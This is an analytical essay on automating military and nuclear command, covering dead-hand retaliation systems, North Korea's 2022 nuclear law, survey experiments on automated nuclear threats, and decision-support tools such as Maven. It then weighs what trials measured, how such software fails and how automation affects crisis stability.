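38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) sets out five ways in which North Korea could make its nuclear forces usable without Kim, each with its own weakness:

- Kim prepares or records an order that goes to commanders if he fears an attack may remove him. He keeps sole authority, but the plan is rigid, and enemies have a strong incentive to kill him before he sends it.
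- A named successor takes over at a separate command centre. The successor could also end the war, but might choose survival over retaliation, or become a rival to Kim in peacetime.
- Kim orders a nuclear strike and leaves the details to the military. He may wait too long and die first, or give the order too early and lose control of the crisis.
- Commanders receive conditional authority to launch if they lose contact with Kim. They can respond quickly, but may misjudge what is happening.
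- Commanders receive authority over short-range weapons only, while Kim keeps control of the missiles that can reach Japan or the United States. This limits the risk to a few elite units.

38 North judged that the 2022 law was closest to an order prepared in advance. The law assigns a group of officials to assist Kim from the decision to its execution, which suggests that people would carry out the plan. "Automatic" would then mean that nobody reconsiders the decision after Kim is gone.

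Lee reads the same clause differently in APLN's commentary. He thinks the arrangement probably resembles Perimeter and that reading delegation into the clause would be excessive. But he expects North Korea to try to build such a system "in the long term", and describes its early-warning system as weak. Without enough sensors, North Korea probably does not have a machine that can recognise an attack and fire by itself.

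North Korea's constitution makes it more likely that people, rather than a machine, would order retaliation. In 2022, 38 North found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor, but Article 89 of the constitution now lets him pass it to a command body. North Korea would have less need for that clause if it had a reliable automated system. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) cites the institute's earlier assessment that North Korea is moving toward a more delegated command structure. Park Won-gon, a South Korean professor whom Kwon quotes, thinks the framework could let a response proceed automatically if Kim cannot decide, though this would not require a computer either.

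The trigger in the 2022 law worries me less for its machinery than for its breadth.

Perimeter reportedly requires both a nuclear explosion and a lost communications link. The North Korean law requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". A conventional missile aimed at a bunker could meet that condition, and a cyber attack might too, depending on who interprets the clause. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the clause could lead to nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication.

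People in the chain of command might interpret the retaliation order cautiously, or obey it at once. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul quoted in Financial Express, expects North Korean officers to follow orders to retaliate. Kim has often replaced his senior commanders, which suggests he trusts them less than Lankov does.

### The case for an American dead hand

In their 2019 *War on the Rocks* article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own system for automated retaliation. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave a president too few minutes to respond, and that an enemy who expected this might try a first strike. They suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which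 would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand.

Automating retaliation would let the president choose a response calmly in peacetime, with advisers and lawyers present. An enemy would also know that it had nothing to gain from surprise. However, a response chosen in peacetime has to cover attacks nobody has imagined, and the machine still has to identify which kind of attack is under way.

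An intercontinental glider saves the attacker only about five minutes, which weakens the argument about time. Stealthy cruise missiles are a better example, but they are dangerous because sensors may miss them altogether, and a computer that relies on those sensors would miss them too. A system could wait for explosions, as Perimeter does, but then it would no longer need to be fast, and the United States could use the same time to find a surviving successor.

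Critics also doubted that anyone could build a trustworthy system, and Schwartz and Horowitz collect their main objections. Engineers train artificial intelligence on examples, but there are none of a full nuclear war. A program also reflects its makers' assumptions. In the 1980s, a Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its bias contributed to the war scare of 1983. Hackers might also trigger or disable an automatic system. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see benefits in using artificial intelligence elsewhere in nuclear forces, insist that accountable people must decide on nuclear use.

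If a system that only recommends a response malfunctions, a sceptical officer can still reject its recommendation. Under the 2019 proposal, the last human decision would be the president's approval, given before there was any warning to assess.

Russia has a better reason than the United States to want such a system, because it keeps a larger part of its strategic force on land and its leaders have long feared a sudden strike on Moscow. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that states are more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. By that reasoning, an American dead hand would add a new way to start a war by accident and bring little benefit, since submarines already mostly protect the country's ability to retaliate.

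Moscow might keep Perimeter, its system for retaliating if its leaders are killed, because it lets those leaders wait to confirm a warning before they fire. The system is still not safe, but Americans may be better off with it if the alternative is a Russian leader who fires on an unconfirmed warning.

### Experiments on automated threats

A leader might also automate nuclear weapons to win a dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to prevent a crash. A leader who hands a nuclear threat to a computer might gain the same advantage, since the computer would carry out the threat even though doing so would be ruinous.

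They tested this on two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Participants first read a baseline version of a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used them. Either he kept control of the launch, or Russia's artificial intelligence would launch when its sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

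In the first study, each member of the public saw one of the two nuclear threats. One threat stated outright that Putin would make the final decision, and the other that a computer would. The second study removed that statement, which made the difference between the threats less stark. Because so few MPs took part, each saw both threats, in random order.

The table shows how answers changed when a computer controlled the launch, compared with the same nuclear threat under Putin's control.

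| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line | higher; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | higher, not significant | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
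| Perceived chance of accidental use | over 13 points higher | higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Making the threat explicit had more consistent effects than automating it. In the first study, 35 percent of respondents thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they increased support for British military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects.

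The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to the people who would decide. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer controlled the launch. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was in control, a difference of roughly ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in control, the MPs were less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

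The difference on the seven-point scale is also fragile. Its p-value is about 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 9-point difference is more robust, with a p-value of about 0.01.

A survey cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis, or the advice, intelligence and allied pressure that would reach a prime minister. Participants were also told that the system was switched on, whereas convincing an enemy of this is the hardest part of the strategy. A government can display a missile, but it can hardly prove that a program has no hidden off switch, and an enemy who suspects one has less reason to back down.

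The experiments cover one country's reaction to one aggressor, and the trigger was an ordinary military operation. None of the participants considered a "dead hand", a system that retaliates after an enemy has killed the leader. The results therefore suggest a reason for automating nuclear threats that has little to do with protecting command, and they do not show whether a dead hand would deter an attack on a headquarters.

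## What decision-support software does in a headquarters

Far more officers work with software that makes suggestions than with anything like Perimeter. In American headquarters, the main example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 attempt to use software to label objects in drone video. Maven now puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and proposes weapons to hit them.

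Maven is also a central part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all its services and some allies. The Pentagon is pursuing this goal through many programmes rather than a single network. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort.

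### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and the truck could be a missile launcher. The sighting goes through six steps before a unit fires. The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the textbook methods may differ in detail from Maven's.

The software first merges the drone's report with the data it already has, which includes a radar report of a vehicle 260 metres from where the drone put the truck. The radar's positions are typically wrong by 100 metres and the drone's by 20. The usual method weights each report by one divided by the square of its error, so the drone's report counts 25 times as much and the merged position is 10 metres from where the drone put the truck. But two reports of the same vehicle would typically be only about 100 metres apart (√(100² + 20²)), so there may well be two trucks. If the software merges the reports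 anyway, one truck disappears from the map. An intelligence officer can separate them again, but US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and its officers could hardly check every merger by hand.

Next, an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, estimates what the truck is. Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. This check matters because launchers are rare. If 20 of the 10,000 vehicles in the area are launchers, and the classifier finds 90 percent of them but mislabels 1 percent of the other vehicles as launchers, Maven draws 18 correct boxes and about 100 wrong ones.

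The confirmed target joins a list. Software can rank the list by a score, such as each target's importance multiplied by the chance that it will still be there when a weapon arrives. A launcher with an importance of 10 and a 50 percent chance of staying put scores 5, so it ranks below a fuel depot with an importance of 6 that cannot move. A commander may well disagree with that ranking, since the launcher could fire in the meantime. Targeting officers and lawyers remove any target that the law or the commander's orders protect, and the commander or a deputy approves what is left.

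A larger operation needs courses of action, which are alternative plans for reaching the same goal. A program can search through combinations of routes, timings and supporting aircraft, then simulate each one to estimate its risk, fuel use and delay. In Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund describes a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling and suppressing air defences. The program gives the staff a set of plans, and the commander chooses one.

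An optimiser is a program that matches weapons to targets by looking for the best overall assignment. Suppose an aircraft could hit the launcher in 10 minutes or an enemy radar in 15, while a missile battery would need 12 minutes for the launcher and 40 for the radar. If the aircraft is sent to the launcher because it is faster, the battery has to take the radar, which survives for 40 minutes. Giving the launcher to the battery delays that strike by 2 minutes but frees the aircraft to hit the radar in 15. Maven compares options by time, distance and fuel. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes a weapon and munition for each target. An operations officer accepts the proposal or picks another.

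The final step is writing the order. A template can supply the coordinates, weapon and time, and a language model can summarise the reports behind them. Maven's language tools answer questions about documents and suggest next steps. An officer with the authority to release the order then checks and sends it. In Maven, a user can choose the target, pick the weapon, order the strike and watch the result on the same system. This saves a lot of time, but it also means that an approval may take no more than a click.

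### Programmes in late 2026

More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Since 1 October, a new licence has given every Marine Corps command access to it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard also wants Maven, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

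The US Army is buying separate software, called Next Generation Command and Control, for its field units. The weapons company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for it on 5 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, and Palantir supplies part of the data layer. NATO's version of Maven went to the command that runs the alliance's operations, so it serves large headquarters more than brigades in the field.

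Ukraine built much of its own software during the war. Its main system, Delta, began with volunteers and now belongs to the defence ministry. It shows reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map that a battalion can open on a tablet, and recognition software marks vehicles in the drone video. Other Ukrainian programs calculate artillery fire. Most of this software displays and ranks information, and officers still make the decisions.

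Much less is known about what Chinese headquarters use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a free language model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. It was unclear whether any unit had adopted the result. The same year, the *South China Morning Post* described a program at China's National Defence University that plays the senior commander in computer war games. Its developers keep it in the laboratory. These projects show an interest in automated planning, but they do not show that working command posts use it.

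### What officials have confirmed about Iran

American officials say publicly that they used Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Terrill cites an official figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and CSIS gives a figure of more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours.

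CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But planners can choose the targets for an opening attack long in advance, so that total probably reflects preparation more than speed. Together the figures imply that the pace then fell to about 330 targets a day for the next three days and about 320 a day for the rest of the campaign. That rate is still very high, but it also depends on how many aircraft and bombs were available, which software does not change.

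The official numbers don't separate targets that software found from targets that analysts already knew and looked up in Maven, and they don't include an error rate. According to press reports cited by CSIS, American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during the war. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The combined fiftyfold gain would be extraordinary, and an anonymous estimate is weak evidence for it.

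Some of the software was used for purposes other than choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

### What the trials measured

The most widely repeated result comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop Maven for directing artillery and air strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

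Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023 to learn how the Army had developed the software. Nobody timed the two cells on the same targets. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, whereas the corps fired at practice targets, and the study doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. Still, the difference in staff is so large that any threatened headquarters would want the saving even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of ten.

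The Air Force runs trials that come closer to experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in an unclassified building in Las Vegas. The team developing its battle-management system leads them with a training squadron and the service's research laboratory. In the second trial, in summer 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Crews then worked with and without the tools. The third trial included British and Canadian operators and required the software to produce whole courses of action.

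*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is an official account of the second trial from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The War Zone also covered the trial in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and interviewed Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team.

| Trial | Comparison | Speed | Quality | Source |
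|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, to 2024 | About 20 people with Maven in exercises; more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003 | About equal | No separate measure | Probasco |
| DASH 2, 2025, official account | Crews with and without software | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Software about as accurate as people | Department of War |
| DASH 2, 2025, General Claude's account | The same | 8 seconds against 16 minutes; 10 options against 3 | Some options were unworkable | The War Zone |
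| DASH 3, 2025 | Software's plans and typical human plans | Under 1 minute against about 19 | 97% workable for the best software; 48% for people | Henley |

The gain in speed looks real, but its size is uncertain. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, yet Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes Ohlund as saying the machines were 16 times faster. Ohlund may have been measuring something else, such as how long a crew took to reach a decision with the software's help. That measure would be more useful, because a crew still has to choose from the options the software lists.

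The quality results are weaker. The 97 percent in the third trial is the best software's result, while the 48 percent is typical human performance. A fair comparison would compare the best software with the best crew, or typical software with a typical crew. Henley also doesn't say who judged whether a plan would work, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The organisers were developing this kind of software, so blind judging would have made the result much more convincing.

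More options can also become a burden. In the second trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to read one program's output. The programs ranked their solutions, so in practice an officer would read only the top few and would miss a good plan ranked fiftieth.

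Later trials have not settled these questions. The Air Force again claimed faster decisions after a follow-on experiment in May 2026, while its analysts were still working through the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In the most recent sprint, which collected data on workload, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports the laboratory's view that good software can free up an operator's attention, which is plausible but does not establish that the software improves plans.

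### Missile defence had automatic firing first

Crews who defend against missiles have far less time than a targeting cell. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile is flying at 5 metres. The horizon formula used earlier for gliders gives a horizon of 16 km for the radar and 8 km for the missile, so the radar first detects the missile about 24 km away. At three times the speed of sound, roughly 1 km per second, the missile arrives about 24 seconds later.

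A ship has to destroy an incoming missile some distance away, say 5 km. The missile reaches that point 19 seconds after it appears, and an interceptor flying at 1 km per second needs 5 seconds to get there. This leaves 14 seconds to detect the missile, track it, identify it, decide and fire. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has the same 14 seconds for all of them.

Navies and air-defence units adopted automatic firing modes decades before headquarters began using language models. The American Aegis system on warships, the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile battery all have one. The crew sets conditions beforehand, such as speed, height, direction and the lack of a friendly identification signal. In automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets the conditions unless the crew stops it. The crew can also choose a slower mode in which a person must approve each shot, and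 commonly does so when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Shipboard missile defense is the clearest case of a military threat producing automation, because a crew without an automatic mode could lose the ship. But the same reasoning doesn't carry over easily to the rest of a headquarters. An incoming missile has no one aboard and is fairly easy to describe in advance by its speed and path, and a mistaken shot at empty sky wastes only an interceptor. A mistaken shot at an aircraft can kill its crew, as happened when Patriot batteries shot down allied planes in 2003. A truck under some trees is much harder to describe with a few numbers, and the staff usually has minutes or hours to check what it is.

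### How the software fails

Even simple software can fail in ways its users don't expect. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a binary number cut off after 24 digits, so each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Software that corrected the error reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

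No enemy had interfered with the battery, and its crew had no way to see that anything was wrong. Software that has learned from examples is even harder to check, because engineers cannot point to the line of code that contains the mistake.

Changes in weather commonly make algorithms less accurate. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed this happening to one algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped, which they could do because they knew roughly what the right answers looked like. A unit that arrives in an unfamiliar country, or faces vehicles covered with home-made cages against drones, may take longer to notice the drop.

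Software can also reach a bad answer from correct data. In the second Air Force trial, General Claude said, a program proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. The optimiser lacked the rule that infrared seekers work badly in cloud. The program had not invented anything, so "hallucination", The War Zone's word for such errors, fits poorly. Adding the rule fixes that case, but a battle involves a great many such rules, and two weeks were not enough to write them all down. In the third trial, the organisers introduced weather by hand, using cards that announced delays or closed airfields, so the trial did not fully test whether the problem had been fixed.

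Invented content is more likely when a language model drafts the text. For example, the model might write an order that includes a bridge not found in any report. Ohlund told Henley that his team saw no hallucinations in the third trial, but he was still wary of models that had not learned military jargon. Even if observers check 300 outputs in a trial and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be about 1 percent, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of checks. The head of the agency that then ran part of Maven said the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At a 1 percent error rate, ten of those would be wrong.

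The damage from a lost link is harder to notice. Suppose a command post loses contact with its drones for 15 minutes while the truck drives off at 40 km per hour. The truck could now be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres, but the map may still show it under the trees. Software can help by fading old symbols or drawing a growing circle around them, but it can't determine where the truck went. A ranking program that treats the old position as current will send a weapon to a wood the truck has already left.

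Decision-support software also gives an enemy something new to attack. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that somebody had used a hijacked defence ministry email account to send Delta users false messages about security certificates, with links to programs that stole their files. A user who fell for the message could give away much of what was on the map without the attacker having to break into Delta itself. An internal US Army memo of September 2025, reported by Reuters, warned that the Army could not control who saw what in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, or verify that the software was secure. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems.

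The computers that run this software can also become targets. Pentagon officials told Harper that a shortage of secure computing is one of their biggest challenges, and that they want government-owned data centres as well as computers in containers near the front. A data centre is large and hot and cannot move, and an attack on it could affect every headquarters that uses it. Containers near the front spread the risk but are easier for an enemy to reach.

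A headquarters can also lose software because of a contract dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Claude had powered Maven's language tools until then, and a Pentagon official quoted by CSIS admitted that switching to other models on classified networks was slow. He promised that the department would never again depend on a single model.

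### Why armed forces buy it

Official American documents focus on speed and contain very little about protecting headquarters. Two statements from 2026, for example, do not mention the danger that a missile might kill headquarters staff. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes his aim of giving troops the tools to "detect, deter, and dominate" their enemies. An artificial intelligence strategy from January calls for "Military AI Dominance", according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

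Maven's designers were also mostly trying to solve problems that an army would want to fix even if nobody threatened its headquarters. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch, and different sensors produced data that didn't fit together. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

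Armed forces also adopt decision-support software to save money and effort. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven has since spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and the threat of missile attack probably doesn't explain its use in budgeting.

Palantir's interests are harder to weigh. The Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with the company in 2025, and in August 2026 Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million more for its services. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, notes that the one-page memo did not name the products. In it, Feinberg justified the money on the grounds that Palantir was helping to explain delays in making munitions. Vincent also describes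 close ties between the company and the administration. But Probasco found that in Maven's early years some companies worked on it at a loss or before they had a contract, so eager vendors do not fully explain the push toward these tools. Fashion may explain some of the rest. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 the office that oversees Maven became the Super Intelligence Office and got a new logo.

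The evidence that threats drive adoption is stronger at lower levels of command. The officers who wrote about Russia's wrecked command posts asked for automation, and the brigade commander in Hawaii was preparing to command on the move. Computers in containers near the front also make sense for an army that expects to lose its links to the rear. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven under a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters" initiative, but neither the initiative's name nor its stated purpose is about surviving an attack.

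The threat to headquarters probably explains the design of some new systems, especially small and mobile ones, better than it explains why the Pentagon started buying this software. Once the software is in place, the original reason for buying it matters less, because if 20 people really can do most of the work of 2,000, a commander who comes under missile attack can split up the staff the same week.

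## How automated command affects crisis stability and escalation

Software that keeps a threatened headquarters working could make war less likely, because an enemy would gain less by attacking the headquarters. The software could also make war more likely if it malfunctions or makes the enemy fear for its own command. A small model of the decision to strike first helps to separate these effects.

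### When striking first looks better than waiting

Two nuclear states are in a crisis, and one leader has to decide whether to attack now or wait. Let D1 be the damage that leader's state suffers if it strikes first, mostly from whatever the enemy can still fire back. Let D2 be the damage if the enemy strikes first. The leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, and that otherwise the crisis will end without a war. Striking costs D1 for certain, while waiting costs p × D2 on average. Striking first is therefore the cheaper choice when

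p > D1/D2

When both sides can retaliate whatever happens, a country that strikes first suffers nearly as much damage as it would if it were struck first. If the damage on an invented scale is 90 for striking first and 100 for being struck first, a leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure of being attacked before striking first made sense. But if the enemy's command is vulnerable, a strike on it might stop many of the enemy's weapons from being fired. If that lowers the damage from striking first to 50, the threshold falls to 50 percent, although neither leader has become more aggressive.

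*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's version of the same idea, that the balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. A state with a weak command lowers the enemy's threshold for attacking, not its own. But its leaders can see that the enemy now has more reason to attack, and raise their own estimate of p, the probability of an enemy attack. If both commands are weak, each side's fear increases the other's, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

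The model probably makes a first strike look more tempting than it is. A D1 of 50 may be the average of two equally likely outcomes, such as suffering 10 if the strike on the command works and 90 if it fails. Few leaders would treat that gamble as equal to a certain loss of 50. The model also leaves out the people the first strike would kill. In the 2023 cyber wargame, no team whose own nuclear command was vulnerable used nuclear weapons unless it could also disable the enemy's. The model is better at showing whether a change makes a first strike more or less tempting than at predicting when a leader would attack.

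### Automatic retaliation and its accidents

Automatic retaliation can push the enemy's threshold for attacking back up. If missiles will launch even after the leaders die, killing the leaders no longer spares the attacker much damage, so D1 returns toward 90. But automatic retaliation also creates a new way for a war to start by mistake.

The table compares the two effects using invented percentages. It includes only the risk of accidental use that automation adds to the existing risk.

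| Invented case | Deliberate attack, per crisis | Added accidental use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Automation | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Automation that fails half as often | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Automation that the enemy does not know about or believe in | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Automation in a rivalry where the risk of attack was 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

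In the second row, automation prevents more than half of the deliberate attacks but still raises the total risk from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. Automation would lower the total risk if it added less than 0.6 percentage points of accidental-use risk, or if the starting risk of deliberate attack were above about 1.3 percent and automation removed 60 percent of it. A system that the enemy does not know about or believe in has the worst effect, because it adds a risk of accidental use without deterring attack.

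A government might do better by switching the system on only in the most dangerous crises. Suppose nine crises each carry a 0.5 percent risk of deliberate attack and a tenth carries a 5.5 percent risk, which again averages 1.0 percent. If the system runs only in the tenth, the risk of deliberate attack there falls to 2.2 percent and accidents add 0.8 percent, so the average risk across all ten falls to 0.75 percent. Perimeter's designers apparently had this selective use in mind. However, the worst crisis is also the most likely to produce explosions and broken communication links that confuse the system. Switching it on would reduce the total risk only if its accident rate in that crisis stayed below 3.3 percent.

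Perimeter's defenders could also object that the table leaves out accidents that automation prevents. Leaders who trust the system may wait instead of launching on an unclear warning. If this lowers the risk of accidental use by 0.3 percentage points, the total in the second row falls to 0.9 percent, slightly below the total without automation.

Nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to settle the matter. By the rule of thumb used earlier for software errors, twenty crises without a nuclear war would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 15 percent per crisis, so a difference between 1.0 and 1.2 percent is far too small to detect. The case for or against a particular system therefore has to rest on how it could fail and what the enemy would believe about it.

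### How software could steady a crisis

Most military software has much less authority than a dead hand, and some of it could make a first strike less attractive without adding a trigger. Horowitz and colleagues present both this argument and the case against automation.

Better warning lowers p, the leader's estimate that an attack is coming. Programs can go through far more satellite images and radio intercepts than analysts can, and a leader who can see that the enemy's bombers are still parked has less reason to expect an attack. An enemy who knows it is being watched this closely also has less hope of surprise. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that artificial intelligence should be used throughout nuclear command because it would greatly help early warning and detection, as long as the president keeps the decision to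 use nuclear weapons.

By processing data faster, warning software could also give leaders extra minutes to decide before an intercontinental missile lands. Automation has already let both nuclear superpowers relax their peacetime nuclear postures slightly. After the Cold War, Russia removed the wartime targets from its missiles, and the United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean. Horowitz and colleagues think both governments accepted this partly because computers could restore the real targets in about ten seconds. But a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly revert to its wartime target in the United States.

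The third benefit is sturdier communications. A network that can reroute messages when jamming or a missile disables a relay makes decapitation harder, and so raises the enemy's D1. Uncrewed aircraft that stay up for days could relay messages if satellites failed. In 1968, the United States began using a simple automated system to send orders to its bombers and missiles. Once a person had started a transmission, the system could finish it even if the command centres were then destroyed. This is the most convincing of the three benefits because a communications network can make retaliation more certain without interpreting anything.

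Better warning is a less dependable benefit of automation. No programmer has data on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack against a nuclear power, because nobody has ever launched one. Preparations to launch on warning may also look much like preparations to strike first. Years of good performance in peacetime could lead users to trust a program in a crisis it was never tested on.

Officials' greatest fears also affect how they set up the software. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors will miss a disarming strike. A program tuned to avoid missing an attack will raise more alarms, so the same technology could make one government calmer and another more agitated.

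Much of this is still a forecast. Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that, at the Pentagon, putting artificial intelligence into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues on protecting nuclear networks from cyber attack.

### When both sides automate

A fast automated system that works well alone may cause escalation when it interacts with another one. Suppose one state programs an air-defence battery to fire at any drone that comes within 20 kilometres, and its neighbour programs its drones to attack any battery that fires. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and careful staff on each side have approved it. But if the wind blows one of the neighbour's drones within 20 kilometres of the battery, the battery will fire and the drones will attack it, even though neither state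 chose to start a fight.

If each reply takes ten seconds, two opposing automated systems can exchange sixty strikes in the ten minutes it might take to reach and brief a defence minister. Human crews who needed five minutes for each reply would have exchanged two. If every reply is 10 percent larger than the one before, two replies increase the violence by about a fifth, and sixty would increase it about 300 times, though one side would run out of weapons first. If every reply is 10 percent smaller, sixty replies reduce the violence to almost nothing. Speed therefore hastens escalation if the programmed replies are larger than the provocation, and de-escalation if they are smaller. A designer can make the replies smaller, or make the system stop after a few shots until an officer restarts it, but an enemy who learns about the pause can attack during it.

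CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* repeats the common warning that such exchanges could produce "flash wars". Horowitz and colleagues argue more carefully, in a footnote, that some automation may help when only one side has it and do harm when both do. If one side's computers save it ten minutes, its leaders can use that time to think. If the other side's computers also save ten minutes, the attack may arrive ten minutes earlier, leaving leaders on both sides with no more time to think than before and less room to correct a mistake.

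Diplomacy needs time when nothing irreversible happens. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers leaned at first toward an air strike, but he later chose a naval blockade. Their recorded discussions ran to 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Software would not have forced Kennedy to decide sooner while the two sides were only watching each other. It would have mattered more if their forces had already been fighting fast enough to destroy a fleet or an air force in an afternoon. A government that expects to lose that quickly may put its nuclear forces on alert, give launch authority to field commanders or automate part of the launch process, so automation in a conventional war can create pressure to automate nuclear command.

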